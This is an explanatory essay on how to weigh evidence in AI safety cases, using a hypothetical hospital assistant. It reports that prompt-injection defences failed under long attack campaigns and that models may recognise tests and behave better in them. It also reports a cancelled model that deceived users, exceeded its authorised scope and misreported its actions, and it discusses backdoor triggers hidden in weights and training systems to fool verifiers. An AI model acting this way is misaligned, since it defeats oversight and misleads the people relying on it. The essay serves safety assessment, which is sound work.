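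These studies may exaggerate how weak defences are in general. Successful attacks are easier to publish than failed ones, and Nasr and colleagues deliberately ignored the resources an attack required. They tested whether each defence could fail, as cryptographers do, rather than how likely a particular attacker is to succeed. Still, most of the 12 defences had clean results, which were weak evidence of what a determined attacker could do.

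*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes automated campaigns of 500 rounds that tried to make models disclose protected information. Every defence that relied on the model's own behaviour eventually failed, and the strongest lasted between 247 and 277 rounds. A developer who had stopped at round 200 would have reported no leaks from the strongest defences. The one defence that has held up so far, a filter on the model's output, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

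The 15,000 attacks are not a random sample, so applying the rule of three to that last figure would not show that fewer than one attack in 5,000 would get through. A new attacker might succeed at the first attempt. The result still favours putting a filter after the hospital's language model. But a program can recognise protected information more easily than dangerous advice, so the hospital's filter needs its own tests.

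### Models that recognise tests

Random testing also relies on a model treating a test question as it would treat the same question on the ward. A similar assumption failed for Volkswagen's diesel cars. The company admitted in 2015 that their software detected official emissions tests and fully reduced pollution only during those tests. The networks with hidden backdoors that Szász and colleagues built could also behave differently in different computing environments.

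Even without a planted trigger, a language model can sometimes recognise a test, because its training text includes many descriptions of AI tests. The clue might be an unlikely story, a patient with a stock name or a question that is too neatly phrased. If the model gives safer answers when it detects a test, the rule of three no longer gives a valid bound on its failure rate in ordinary use. Suppose it recognises 90% of the test questions and always answers those safely. Only 30,000 of 300,000 clean answers are then evidence about its behaviour on the ward, and the bound weakens from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000. If it recognises every question, the test provides no evidence about ordinary use.

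Dziemian and colleagues' competition shows how hard it is to detect this effect from success rates. Attacks succeeded in 2.5% of attempts in the coding scenarios, which were built from transcripts of real sessions, and in 4.8% of attempts in scenarios where the agent used other tools. If the models had behaved better when a situation looked artificial, attacks might have succeeded more often in the realistic coding scenarios. But the two groups also differed in their tasks, and Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the realistic scenarios may have resembled the models' safety training. The comparison therefore doesn't settle whether the models recognised which scenarios were artificial.

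The hospital could check more directly by mixing real staff questions with test questions and asking the model which are which. If it does no better than chance, the test questions are probably realistic enough. But a model that conceals dangerous behaviour might also conceal what it recognises, so the developer could train a small classifier on the model's internal activity to separate the two groups. The classifier may pick up differences that don't influence the answers, so its success would be a reason to improve the test, not proof that the model behaves differently on the two groups.

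A better solution is to test the model in use. If a pharmacist reviews a random sample of real answers, the questions have the right distribution, and there is no separate test for the model to recognise. At 500 questions a day, though, reviewing 300,000 answers would take 600 days even if the pharmacist checked every one, and any failure would happen in real use. The hospital would have to start with a weaker claim and have the pharmacist approve answers before staff see them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, also describes combining tests with monitoring. OpenAI tests a model's alignment, closely monitors its behaviour when OpenAI staff use it, and adds safeguards for outside users.

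### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. It gave up a model that it expected to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what users asked without checking back. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one about staying within its authorised scope and one about reporting what it had done.

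This result is easier to use than a failure rate because it compares the model with its predecessor. OpenAI only needed to know that the model deceived people more often than the previous model did on the same kind of test, not how often it would do so in real use. If the test situations were unrealistic, they were presumably unrealistic for both models.

Test recognition also casts less doubt on a bad result than on a good one. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test would look better than it is, so test recognition is unlikely to explain a poor score. (It could if the model mistook an obviously artificial situation for a game and behaved worse than it otherwise would.) If GPT-6.1 Astra had scored better than its predecessor, OpenAI would have had to ask whether the new model was more honest or just better at spotting tests.

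On the same day, OpenAI published early guidelines for documenting the safety of its training runs. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". The tests of GPT-6.1 Astra provided strong enough evidence to stop a release, even without a safety case. A decision to release a model needs more than tests, because someone then has to argue that the model is safe based on testers not finding failures.

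### When a clean result deserves weight

When red-teaming finds no failures, the strength of that evidence depends largely on the search, so the safety case has to describe how long the search ran and why it ended. A team that stopped because its budget ran out has learned less than one that continued well past the point where earlier versions of the model had failed. In the 500-round campaigns, that point came after round 247 for the strongest defences.

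The testers' skill can matter more than their number. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) describes a ten-day contest held in September 2025 with 217 active participants. About 98% solved the introductory task, but only about 34% solved the last one. If a developer had hired three of these players at random, there would have been a 29% chance that none of them had solved the last task, and the developer might have reported finding no failures in a system that over 70 people had broken. With ten players, the chance would have been under 2%.

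Some red-teaming discoveries depend on a single person. Dziemian and colleagues found five families of attack that worked in several scenarios with only small changes. One participant supplied every attack in the largest family, which succeeded in 21 of 41 scenarios and against nine models. Without that participant, the organisers might have judged the same models much more favourably.

Testers also need access. A red team that knows how the hospital's filter works and sees its scores can adapt to it, as Nasr and colleagues did with published defences. If the team can't get past the filter, an outsider with less information will probably find it even harder. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems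 from a secure environment on its premises. Such access makes a favourable result more credible, provided the assessors can also publish an unfavourable one.

The most direct evidence of a red team's ability is that it finds planted faults, just as planted counterexamples can test a verifier. The hospital's developer could train a copy of the language model to give dangerous advice in response to 20 kinds of question, and have the red team search it without knowing the number or the kinds. If the team finds 12, it would probably miss about 40% of similar faults in the real model. If it finds all 20, we can be 95% confident, by the reasoning behind the rule of three, that its miss rate is below about 14%. This reasoning applies here if the planted faults are a fair sample of the faults that matter and the team finds or misses each one independently. Neither condition is certain to hold, and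 faults that a developer thinks of may be easier to find than those that arise in training.

The hospital could include these details in its safety case instead of writing only "Red-teaming found no serious problems." For example, it could write: "Eight testers, three of them pharmacists, spent 400 hours testing this version of the model and filter. They could see the filter's scores. They found 18 of 20 faults planted in a copy, and they found no way to obtain dangerous advice from the version on the ward." A reviewer can check each of these claims and ask what the two missed faults had in common.

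## Estimates of rare failures from unproved assumptions

Suppose the assistant's supplier wants to sell it to thousands of hospitals, whose staff will ask it about a billion questions. The supplier wants to claim that fewer than one answer in a billion recommends a lethal dose. Testing would require three billion safe answers in a row, by the rule of three, and the language model is far too large for a verifier to handle. The supplier can still estimate the failure rate from quantities that are easier to measure, using an assumption that nobody has proved.

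### The presumption of independence

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives a simple example. (The center is a non-profit group that works on estimating how often an AI system would cause a catastrophe.) A failure occurs only when three conditions hold at once, and each condition holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the failure rate is

10<sup>−6</sup> × 10<sup>−6</sup> × 10<sup>−6</sup> = 10<sup>−18</sup>.

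Observing such a failure directly would take about 10<sup>18</sup> random inputs, but about three million are enough to roughly measure the three separate rates.

But if the three conditions always occur together, the failure rate is 10<sup>−6</sup>. The separate rates are the same in both cases, so the calculation still gives 10<sup>−18</sup>. That is too low by a factor of 10<sup>12</sup>, and the error can't be detected from the result.

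A developer who recorded all three conditions on the same three million inputs would probably notice an overlap this complete. A slight overlap is harder to detect. Suppose one question in a billion, perhaps a garbled order pasted in by a nurse, sets off all three conditions. This raises each separate rate by only 0.1%, and three million inputs have a 99.7% chance of including no such question. Yet the failure rate is now at least 10<sup>−9</sup>, a billion times the estimate. The samples that measured the separate rates can't rule out this kind of common-cause failure.

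In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) defend multiplying the probabilities of two events as the default way to estimate how often both happen, until someone finds a connection between them. If nothing is known about how the events are related, there is no more reason to guess that one makes the other more likely than that it makes it less likely.

Their main example is pairs of primes such as 11 and 13. Near a million, about one number in 14 is prime, so if primes were independent, x and x + 2 would both be prime for about one x in 190. Known corrections raise this estimate by about 30%, and the result agrees with the actual counts. The same reasoning gives one in 190 for x and x + 1, but one of two neighbouring numbers is always even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. The method would even assign probability 1 to there being infinitely many pairs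 of neighbouring primes. Christiano and colleagues explain that its probabilities allow for chance but not for a connection that everyone has overlooked. Likewise, the 10<sup>−18</sup> in the first example does not allow for a mistake about independence, which is by far the most likely way for it to be wrong.

### Carrying averages through a network

Assumptions of this kind can also take an estimate through a neural network, layer by layer, without running the network. Take the tiny network that illustrated bounds,

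y = ReLU(x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub>) + ReLU(x<sub>2</sub> − x<sub>1</sub>),

and let x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub> be independent random numbers between 0 and 1. The output is the distance between them, which averages 1/3. An estimator can work at several levels of detail:

1. Mean propagation keeps only the average of each quantity. Both differences average 0, and ReLU(0) is 0, so the estimate for y is 0.
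2. A better estimator also keeps variances, which measure how widely each quantity spreads. Each difference has a variance of 1/6. If its values followed a bell curve, its ReLU would average 0.163, so the estimate for y is 0.326.
3. Covariance propagation also keeps track of how quantities vary together. If the two ReLU outputs were independent, y would have a variance of 0.114, twice the true value of 0.056. In fact one output is always zero when the other is positive. Taking this into account gives 0.061.

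Means and covariances are the first two orders in a series of statistics called cumulants. The third order measures how lopsided a distribution is, and higher orders measure further departures from a bell curve. Cumulant propagation carries all of these forward up to a chosen order, but higher orders require much more computation. For a layer with 256 neurons, the table of covariances has 65,536 entries and the table of third-order cumulants has almost 17 million.

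Bound propagation goes through the same layers but carries guaranteed ranges:

| Method | Result for the tiny network | Kind of result |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | y is never above 2 | Guaranteed, but loose |
| CROWN | y is never above 1 | Guaranteed, and exact here |
| Mean propagation | y averages 0 | Best guess, badly wrong |
| Means and variances | y averages 0.326 | Best guess, about 2% too low |

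A developer can't learn what is typical from a guaranteed range, and the midpoint of the range is a poor guess. Christiano and colleagues show this with two unknown bits, which have four possible combinations. If nobody can prove anything about the bits, the guaranteed range for each combination's probability is 0 to 1, and the midpoint is 1/2. The four probabilities then add up to 2, but they should add up to 1 because exactly one combination must be right.

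The best guesses are least reliable at the extremes. The bell curve that gave a good estimate of the average also implies that in 1.4% of cases x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub> differ by more than 1, which is impossible. This error at least overestimates how often extreme values occur. But if a quantity reaches extreme values more often than a bell curve predicts, the bell curve underestimates how often they occur. A safety case about rare failures depends on those values.

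### Tests on small language models

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) turned this into a problem with checkable answers, which they called low probability estimation. They fed random sequences of a few dozen tokens (words or pieces of words) to trained transformers with one, two or four layers. The task was to estimate how often a model would predict a particular token next. They chose tokens with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, which they measured by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs. The estimation methods could use only about 65,000 runs.

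Importance sampling chooses inputs that make the rare output more common, then corrects the estimate for that change. If a word that helps to trigger the output normally appears in one input in 1,000, the estimator might put it in half of the inputs and count each success as 1/500 of a success. The method is a form of red-teaming that also tracks probabilities, and it needs to find at least one input that triggers the output.

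Activation extrapolation can estimate the probability of a rare token without finding an input that produces it. Wu and Hilton's main version takes the network's internal state just before the output, splits it into two parts and treats the parts as independent, so it can combine every first part with every second part. About 65,000 runs therefore yield 4.3 billion artificial states, and the estimator counts how many would produce the rare token.

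Importance sampling did better, and both approaches beat random sampling. Wu and Hilton still wanted to develop the other approach, because importance sampling relies on a search for inputs that produce the rare output, and that search can fail completely. Suppose a model computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles its input into 256 bits. Finding an input that gives a chosen output is infeasible, so importance sampling would return zero. Someone who knows how the function works can treat its output as random and estimate the probability as 2<sup>−256</sup>.

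These scores somewhat overstate the estimators' accuracy, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's raw estimates using known true probabilities, which a hospital wouldn't have. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison without the adjustment. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no input that produced the token, so it returned zero. This is the worst possible error in a safety case, because a reader would take a zero to mean perfect safety. Activation extrapolation avoided zeros but usually overestimated the probabilities, most of all for the rarest tokens.

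Parulekar and Liu also tried a method that estimates a rare event's probability in stages. A one-in-a-billion chance is equivalent to nine successive steps that each have a one-in-ten chance, and each step is easy to measure. The method starts from ordinary internal states, keeps those that come closest to producing the token, varies them and repeats. Its estimates were less biased but more scattered. Some were far too low because the distribution it fitted to the internal states didn't match their real extremes.

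Which method came out best depended on the penalty for underestimates, and a heavy penalty favoured the method that overestimates. A safety reviewer also minds underestimates more, so a supplier would probably do better with an estimator that errs upwards, if someone has shown that it does so on models like the supplier's. So far the evidence comes from models with at most four layers, random inputs and single-token outputs. Even the true values are imprecise at the lower end, where a probability of one in a billion corresponds to about four occurrences in 4.3 billion runs. Parulekar and Liu call their estimates diagnostic evidence, to be combined with other checks.

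### Networks with random weights

Cumulant propagation has had its clearest success on untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated the average output of simple networks with random weights, given random inputs from a bell curve. For networks with 4 hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method beat sampling over a wide range of computing budgets, and in some cases it reached the same error with less than a hundredth of the computation. The advantage was larger with 2 hidden layers. With 8 hidden layers, sampling did better once the method tracked fourth-order cumulants.

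The advantage grew as events became rarer. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a test of whether a number exceeds 3, and estimated how often it does. Sampling with N runs is worse than guessing zero when the probability is below 1/N. With roughly the computation of N = 5,695 runs, their method had a relative error under 30% at probabilities 100 times lower than 1/N, or about one in 570,000. It outperformed the other methods they tried until the probability was nearly 10,000 times lower than 1/N.

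These figures count arithmetic operations. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the current program often takes longer to run than sampling, because nobody has seriously optimised it.

The result also depended on details of the method. When Wu and colleagues left out two corrections, the error stopped shrinking as the networks got wider. They knew the corrections mattered because they had analysed the error mathematically for random networks, and they could confirm it against true values from 17 billion runs. A supplier with a commercial language model would have neither such an analysis nor true values to check against.

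Training is the main obstacle. The method starts from bell curves and adds the simplest departures from them, which are also the largest in a wide random network. Training can create a few complicated relationships among neurons that matter more than all the simple departures, and the method would omit them. In 2025 the center reported substantial but unfinished progress on networks with two layers of weights where only the second layer was trained.

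### The matching sampling principle

The center's hopes for trained networks depend on a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. Under this conjecture, every type of network has an estimator that does at least as well as sampling in the same computing time, provided that the estimator receives a suitable explanation of the particular network's structure. The explanation can be about as long as the network's list of weights. To keep the explanation from simply containing the answer, the full version requires good estimates on average over many randomly chosen questions about the network.

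The estimator also has to be "mechanistic", a word the center has not formally defined but explains with an example. Suppose a simple argument suggests that a network's output averages 0. The estimator runs the network on 100 of its 2<sup>n</sup> possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would put the average at about 1. A mechanistic estimator may count only the inputs it has checked, so its new estimate is 100/2<sup>n</sup>, which is practically zero if n is large. It can't raise its estimate to 1 until it receives an explanation of why the network returns 1.

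This rule looks perverse for a network that always returns 1, but makes more sense for a language model that may recognise tests. Sampled answers carry almost no weight in a mechanistic estimate, so behaving well only in tests would do little to improve the estimate. In the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Michael Winer sums up the rule as never assuming that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour, and extends it to every component of the network.

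The explanation would be little help to the hospital's reviewers, though. The Alignment Research Center expects that it could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, and does not insist that anyone be able to verify it. A pharmacist can't search a few billion numbers for a defeater, so reviewers would have to judge the estimator by its results on other networks.

### Extrapolating from the worst samples

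In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) look at the most dangerous questions in a test and assume that the pattern continues in larger sets of questions, which Winer's rule forbids.

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so a question that has always received safe answers may still have a small chance of receiving a dangerous one. Jones and colleagues call this chance the question's elicitation probability. If the dangerous answer is one particular sentence, they can calculate the probability from those the model assigns to each successive token, without waiting for the model to produce the sentence.

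They found that the highest elicitation probability in a set of questions grows predictably with the size of the set. If the probability is written as a power of ten, each tenfold increase in the number of questions shrinks the exponent by about the same proportion. Suppose the hospital's developer measures the first two rows of this table:

| Number of questions | Highest elicitation probability | Source |
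|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10<sup>−8</sup> | Measured |
| 1,000 | 10<sup>−6</sup> | Measured |
| 10,000 | 10<sup>−4.5</sup>, about 1 in 32,000 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 10<sup>−3.4</sup>, about 1 in 2,400 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 10<sup>−2.5</sup>, about 1 in 340 | Forecast |

The exponent shrinks by a quarter at each step. Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test set.

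They tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to make forecasts for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across a wider range of test sizes, 72% were that close, and about a third were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the questions instead of only the worst ten, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

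The forecasts assume that later questions come from the same source as the test questions. A new kind of ward or an attacker who adapts to the model could break this assumption. The forecasts also assume that the test set is large enough to show how the extremes behave. If the model recommends a lethal dose only when a question contains one odd phrase, a thousand questions without the phrase may all look harmless, and the ten worst would not reveal the danger. The supplier would also have to extrapolate six orders of magnitude, from 1,000 questions to a billion, while Jones and colleagues forecast at most three orders of magnitude beyond their test set.

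### Whether to trust the assumptions

The best argument for such estimates is that the supplier has little other evidence. Proofs are infeasible for large networks, and an average over samples cannot reflect a failure that appears in none of them. But knowledge of how the network works could reveal such a failure, as with SHA-256.

Mathematicians have also reasoned this way with considerable success. Winer considers how many numbers below 2<sup>30</sup> have an even number of prime factors. If a coin toss decided whether each number had an even or odd number of them, the two counts would be equal to within roughly 2<sup>15</sup>. Winer wrote in June 2026 that the independence assumption was unproved but would follow from the Riemann hypothesis. Levent Alpöge's AI-written proof of the hypothesis, which Lean's kernels accepted in November, proves that the imbalance grows hardly faster than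 coin tosses would suggest.

Unlike prime numbers, language models are trained until their behaviour looks good, and this training may favour exactly those connections that an estimator overlooks. Winer concedes that an estimator can perform terribly when its assumptions fail, and that the center doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of structure in a network. The center is betting that a badly wrong estimate always has a reason that somebody could find and add to the explanation. Even if that is true, it won't help a supplier whose safety case is due before anyone has found the reason.

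David Matolcsi, who worked at the center until early 2025, gives its full plan almost no chance of success. One of his objections is that some of what a network learns has no deeper explanation. For example, a model that continues "Barack" with "Obama" has memorised a fact. A program that searches for explanations would have to separate millions of such facts from the few mechanisms that matter.

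Another objection applies even if every estimate is accurate. A deceptive model might behave well until its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number chosen because it is so hard to factor. A random guess would be right about once in 10<sup>308</sup> attempts, so the correct estimate of the failure rate is practically zero. Yet anyone who had the factors could trigger the misbehavior at will. Wu and Hilton suggest using a distribution of inputs wide enough to give every possible input some chance, but the chance of an input with the factors would be too small for any threshold to catch.

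This is a serious problem for a claim that a model will never turn on its users. It matters less for the supplier's claim, which concerns ordinary staff questions. That claim does depend on knowing what staff ask, but Winer accepts sampling for this because the world, unlike the model, hasn't been optimised to fool anyone. The distinction between the world and models is becoming less clear, though. If nurses paste in summaries from another chatbot, an update to that chatbot changes the questions, and the old estimate no longer applies.

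### What would make an estimate usable

A supplier could test an estimator on planted failures with known rates. For example, the developer trains a copy of the language model to recommend a lethal dose whenever a question contains three particular words. A program generates the questions and includes each word independently with probability 1 in 1,000. If the training works, the failure rate is one in a billion. The developer can check that it worked by running the copy on questions with all three words and on questions with only one or two. The people who operate the estimator receive the copy but not the list of words.

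This first copy would be too easy a test for a method that assumes independence, because the developer made the words independent. Other copies should use words that tend to appear together, such as "crush" and "tablet". The true rate would again be known from the program that generates the questions. Suppose the supplier tests 40 copies and no estimate is more than 20 times too low. By the rule of three, errors larger than that should affect fewer than about 7% of similar failures. The supplier could then multiply its estimate for the real model by 20 before using it in the safety case.

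The supplier should also fix the method before seeing the result. Christiano and colleagues warn that even a good estimator can give misleading estimates if someone selects the arguments it receives. A developer does this, perhaps unintentionally, by adding corrections until the estimate falls below one in a billion and then stopping.

The hardest test of the estimator is a network trained to fool it. The center plans to train a model until its estimated rate of catastrophe is acceptably low. Such training could make failures rarer, or it could shift them to places where the estimator's assumptions cause it to miss them. To find out which, the developer can train a copy to keep its planted failure while lowering the estimate. If the estimate drops but the failure rate doesn't, a low estimate is no longer evidence that failures are rare in any model trained to lower it.

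Some networks might have failures that no estimator could detect from the finished weights alone. Winer notes that most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond what one could learn by running it. A failure could in principle be hidden in a network's weights in the same way. The center therefore wants to watch training and record each piece of structure as it forms. A supplier that trains its own model could keep such a record, but one that buys a finished model would have to get it from the developer. Without the record, the buyer could not rule out a deliberately hidden failure.

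## How much confidence one result or several should give

A reviewer who receives a proof, a red-team report or an estimate still has to decide how strongly to believe the claim it supports. Some results raise a claim's probability much more than others, and a simple rule gives the size of the change.

### The likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false. When a check passes,

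odds after = odds before × (chance of a pass if the claim is true) / (chance of a pass if the claim is false).

Statisticians call the last fraction the likelihood ratio. Suppose nine in ten claims like the dose claim are true, so the odds before any check are 9 to 1. A verifier passes 60% of true claims and 1% of false ones, so the likelihood ratio is 60. A pass raises the odds to 540 to 1 and confidence from 90% to 99.8%. Counting gives the same answer. Of 1,000 such claims, 900 are true, and the verifier passes 540 of them. It also passes one of the 100 false claims, so one pass in 541 is a false verification.

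A red team passes a system if its search finds nothing, so it passes every safe system. The table compares the verifier with a red team that also passes 30% of unsafe systems. All the figures are illustrative.

| Check | Passes if the claim is true | Passes if the claim is false | Likelihood ratio | Confidence after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | 60% | 1% | 60 | 99.8% |
| Red team | 100% | 30% | 3.3 | 96.8% |
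| The same verifier, with a system optimised against it | 60% | 50% | 1.2 | 91.5% |

The verifier is unsound and fails to verify 40% of true claims, but a pass from it is much stronger evidence than a pass from the red team. If it passed 90% of true claims instead of 60%, confidence would hardly change, rising to 99.9%. If it passed 0.1% of false claims instead of 1%, the remaining doubt would fall tenfold.

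In the last row, the developer has trained the system until the verifier passes it, and the verifier now accepts half of the false claims. A pass is now almost no evidence, as with an AI prover that exploits kernel bugs, even though the verifier's code hasn't changed.

The rule also applies when the verifier returns "unknown". Confidence stays at 90% if the verifier returns "unknown" equally often for true and false claims because it refutes most of the false ones with counterexamples. If it never finds counterexamples, it returns "unknown" for 40% of true claims and 99% of false ones, and confidence drops to 78%.

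Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, judge evidence by the logarithm of this ratio. In one example with made-up figures, a program passes its tests 98.5% of the time if it is correct and 33% of the time if it is not, so the ratio is only about 3. Passing the tests raises confidence that the program is correct only from 98.5% to 99.5%. The weak point is the test oracle, which decides whether each output is right. If the developer first confirms that the specification is easy to test, the oracle is more likely to be correct, and the ratio rises to about 7.5.

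### Where the rates could come from

A developer can estimate how often a verifier passes true claims by running it on problems whose properties are known to hold. How often it passes false claims matters more and is harder to estimate. The developer can measure this with planted counterexamples, but by the rule of three, supporting a rate below 1% would take about 300 of them with no false verifications. The counterexamples would also have to resemble the faults in real systems.

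Planted faults can also measure how well red teams and human reviewers find errors. Rushby (2010), in *Formalism in Safety Cases*, suggests imagining that someone slightly alters a sound safety case to make it unsound, and asking how confident anyone could be that a reviewer would notice.

Measurements of how well each kind of evidence supports each kind of claim are rare. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, found no trustworthy source for them. To measure this for a system optimised against the verifier, the developer would have to train copies of the system to deceive the verifier and count how many succeed.

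When nobody knows how often the verifier passes false claims, the reviewer can work backwards from the confidence needed for the decision. Raising confidence from 90% to 99% requires a likelihood ratio of 11. If the verifier passes 60% of true claims, it must therefore pass fewer than about 5.5% of false ones. Testing it on about 55 planted false claims, a manageable number, would support that figure if it passed none of them.

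### Failures that two checks share

If one check isn't enough, the developer can add another. Suppose two verifiers each pass 1% of false claims. If their errors are independent, both pass a given false claim 0.01% of the time.

Now suppose a tenth of each verifier's errors come from a fault in a library that both use. Of 100,000 false claims, both verifiers pass 100 because of the library and about eight more because their separate faults happen to coincide. Both therefore pass about 0.11% of false claims, about eleven times the rate if their errors were independent. Improving the rest of either verifier's code would hardly reduce this rate, but repairing the library would remove more than 90% of the joint errors.

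Software engineers have hoped since at least 1978 that separately written programs would fail independently. In N-version programming, first proposed that year according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), several teams write the same program from one specification, and a majority vote decides the output. If each of three programs fails on one input in 1,000 and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a million.

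Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-version Programming* (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Programmers at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program, and the researchers ran them on a million tests. Each version was extremely reliable, but two or more failed on the same test substantially more often than independence would predict.

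Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the paper. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* points out that the experiment examined one hypothesis, that versions fail independently. Voting may still make a system more reliable, but multiplying the failure rates doesn't give the size of the improvement.

Measuring the joint failure rate directly is impractical for the most critical systems. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence at very low failure rates. Showing that two programs fail together less than once in a billion runs takes as many runs as showing that a single program fails that rarely.

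The question has become practical again because language models make programs easy to produce. Shape of Code reports that people have begun to generate many versions of a program from one specification. If the hospital had the same model write two order programs, both would probably contain some of the same misinterpretations of the specification.

Independence also fails when someone builds an input to get past both checks, like the Collatz disproof that two Lean kernels accepted.

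### Arguments with two legs

Checks of different kinds should share fewer faults, so safety engineers often support one claim with two separate lines of argument, called legs. *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) calculates how much confidence a second leg adds in an idealised case.

Littlewood and Wright consider two kinds of evidence that a safety system fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000. The first is a long series of tests in which an oracle, which judges whether each test passed, reports no failures. The second is a proof that the system meets its specification. They make the worst-case assumptions that a wrong oracle never reports a failure and that the proof always succeeds if the specification is wrong. Doubts about the oracle and the specification are linked, because someone who misunderstood the system when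 writing the specification may have built the same mistake into the oracle.

They put these assumptions into a Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain quantities with a probability for each, given those it depends on. With one set of figures, either leg alone leaves a 12% doubt about the claim, and both together leave 4.5%. The second leg removes almost two thirds of the doubt, but multiplying 12% by 12% would suggest only 1.4% remains. With another set, the proof alone leaves 12%, the tests alone leave 7.4%, and both together leave 6.2%, so a developer who already had the tests would gain little from the proof.

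A second leg can even lower confidence. Littlewood and Wright give an example with 10,006 tests:

| Evidence | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 80.0% |
| Successful proof | 96.6% |
| Tests without a failure | 99.96% |
| Both | 96.7% |

The drop occurs because the proof is more than 100 times as likely to succeed if the specification is wrong. In this example, a system with a correct specification has only about a 1% chance of being perfect, so an attempted proof would nearly always fail, whereas with a wrong specification the proof always succeeds. A successful proof therefore raises the probability that the specification is wrong from 0.03% to almost 4%. If the specification is wrong, the oracle probably is too, and then the clean tests are weak evidence.

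Littlewood and Wright acknowledge that real experts may never hold beliefs as extreme as these. They looked for the opposite case, in which clean tests weaken a successful proof, but found none. They did find an example in which 17,921 clean tests, with no proof, reduce confidence from 99.6% to 66.8%, because such a long run without failures suggests that the oracle is missing them.

A developer whose proof of a complicated program succeeds at the first attempt should reread the specification. If the judge finds no dangerous answers among 300,000 from the hospital's language model, the developer should add some known dangerous answers to the test and check whether the judge catches them.

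### Software that may be perfect

A run of tests without failures can't reduce confidence in the claim that a system never fails, because such a system would pass every test. Littlewood and Wright prove this for their model, both for tests alone and for tests added to a successful proof.

Littlewood and Rushby call software "possibly perfect" if there is some chance that it will never fail in use. Perfect software in this sense may still contain a fault, provided that no input in actual use triggers it. A reviewer can then express all the doubts about a proof as one number, the probability that the program is not perfect.

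Proofs support such a claim much better than tests do. Suppose a reviewer gives the hospital's order program an even chance of being perfect, and assumes that otherwise it lets through an excessive dose once in a million orders. A perfect program would pass 100,000 tests, but the imperfect one would also have a 90% chance of passing them all. Passing therefore raises the reviewer's confidence that the program is perfect only from 50% to about 52%. A pass from the verifier with rates of 60% and 1% would raise it to 98%. Tests become less able to distinguish a perfect program from an imperfect one as failures get rarer, but a proof isn't affected by how rare they are because it covers every input.

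Confidence that a program is perfect is also more useful the longer the program runs. A program that fails once in a million orders will fail about ten times in 10 million. But if a reviewer is 98% confident that a program is perfect, the chance that it ever fails is at most 2%, however many orders it handles.

The idea also helps when one program guards against the failures of another. Suppose the dose network proposes more than 10 milligrams for one patient in 10,000, and there is a 2% chance that the order program is imperfect. At worst, an imperfect order program fails on exactly the same patients as the network. The chance that a given patient's excessive dose reaches the pharmacy is still at most

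1/10,000 × 2% = 1/500,000.

This calculation assumes that the reviewer's doubts about the two programs are unrelated. If one misunderstanding about units could have caused errors in both programs, the true figure may be higher. The programs don't have to fail independently for the calculation to hold, so Knight and Leveson's result is no objection to it.

### Doubts about the numbers

A full safety case has many claims, and researchers have proposed ways to combine the confidence in each into one figure for the whole case. Graydon and Holloway examined 12 such methods. They made small changes to the methods' published examples and got implausible results from nine of the methods. The other three had no published example that Graydon and Holloway could reproduce or adapt.

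One safety argument covers 21 hazards. When the evidence about one hazard goes from good to very bad, the overall safety score falls only from 0.801 to 0.765, and the argument still passes. If the analyst lists 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard, the same bad evidence gives a score of 0.079, and the argument fails. With another method, reducing confidence in the completeness of the hazard list from 99.9% to 0.1% lowers confidence in safety only from 90.0% to 86.4%.

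Graydon and Holloway object that hardly anyone has tested whether the methods' results are trustworthy, though they don't dispute the underlying probability theory. The main evidence was an experiment with 31 students and a survey of 21 experts. Better evidence would show that different analysts reach similar figures and that systems with high scores have fewer accidents. Agreement between analysts would not be enough, since they would also agree perfectly if the method gave "medium confidence" for every system.

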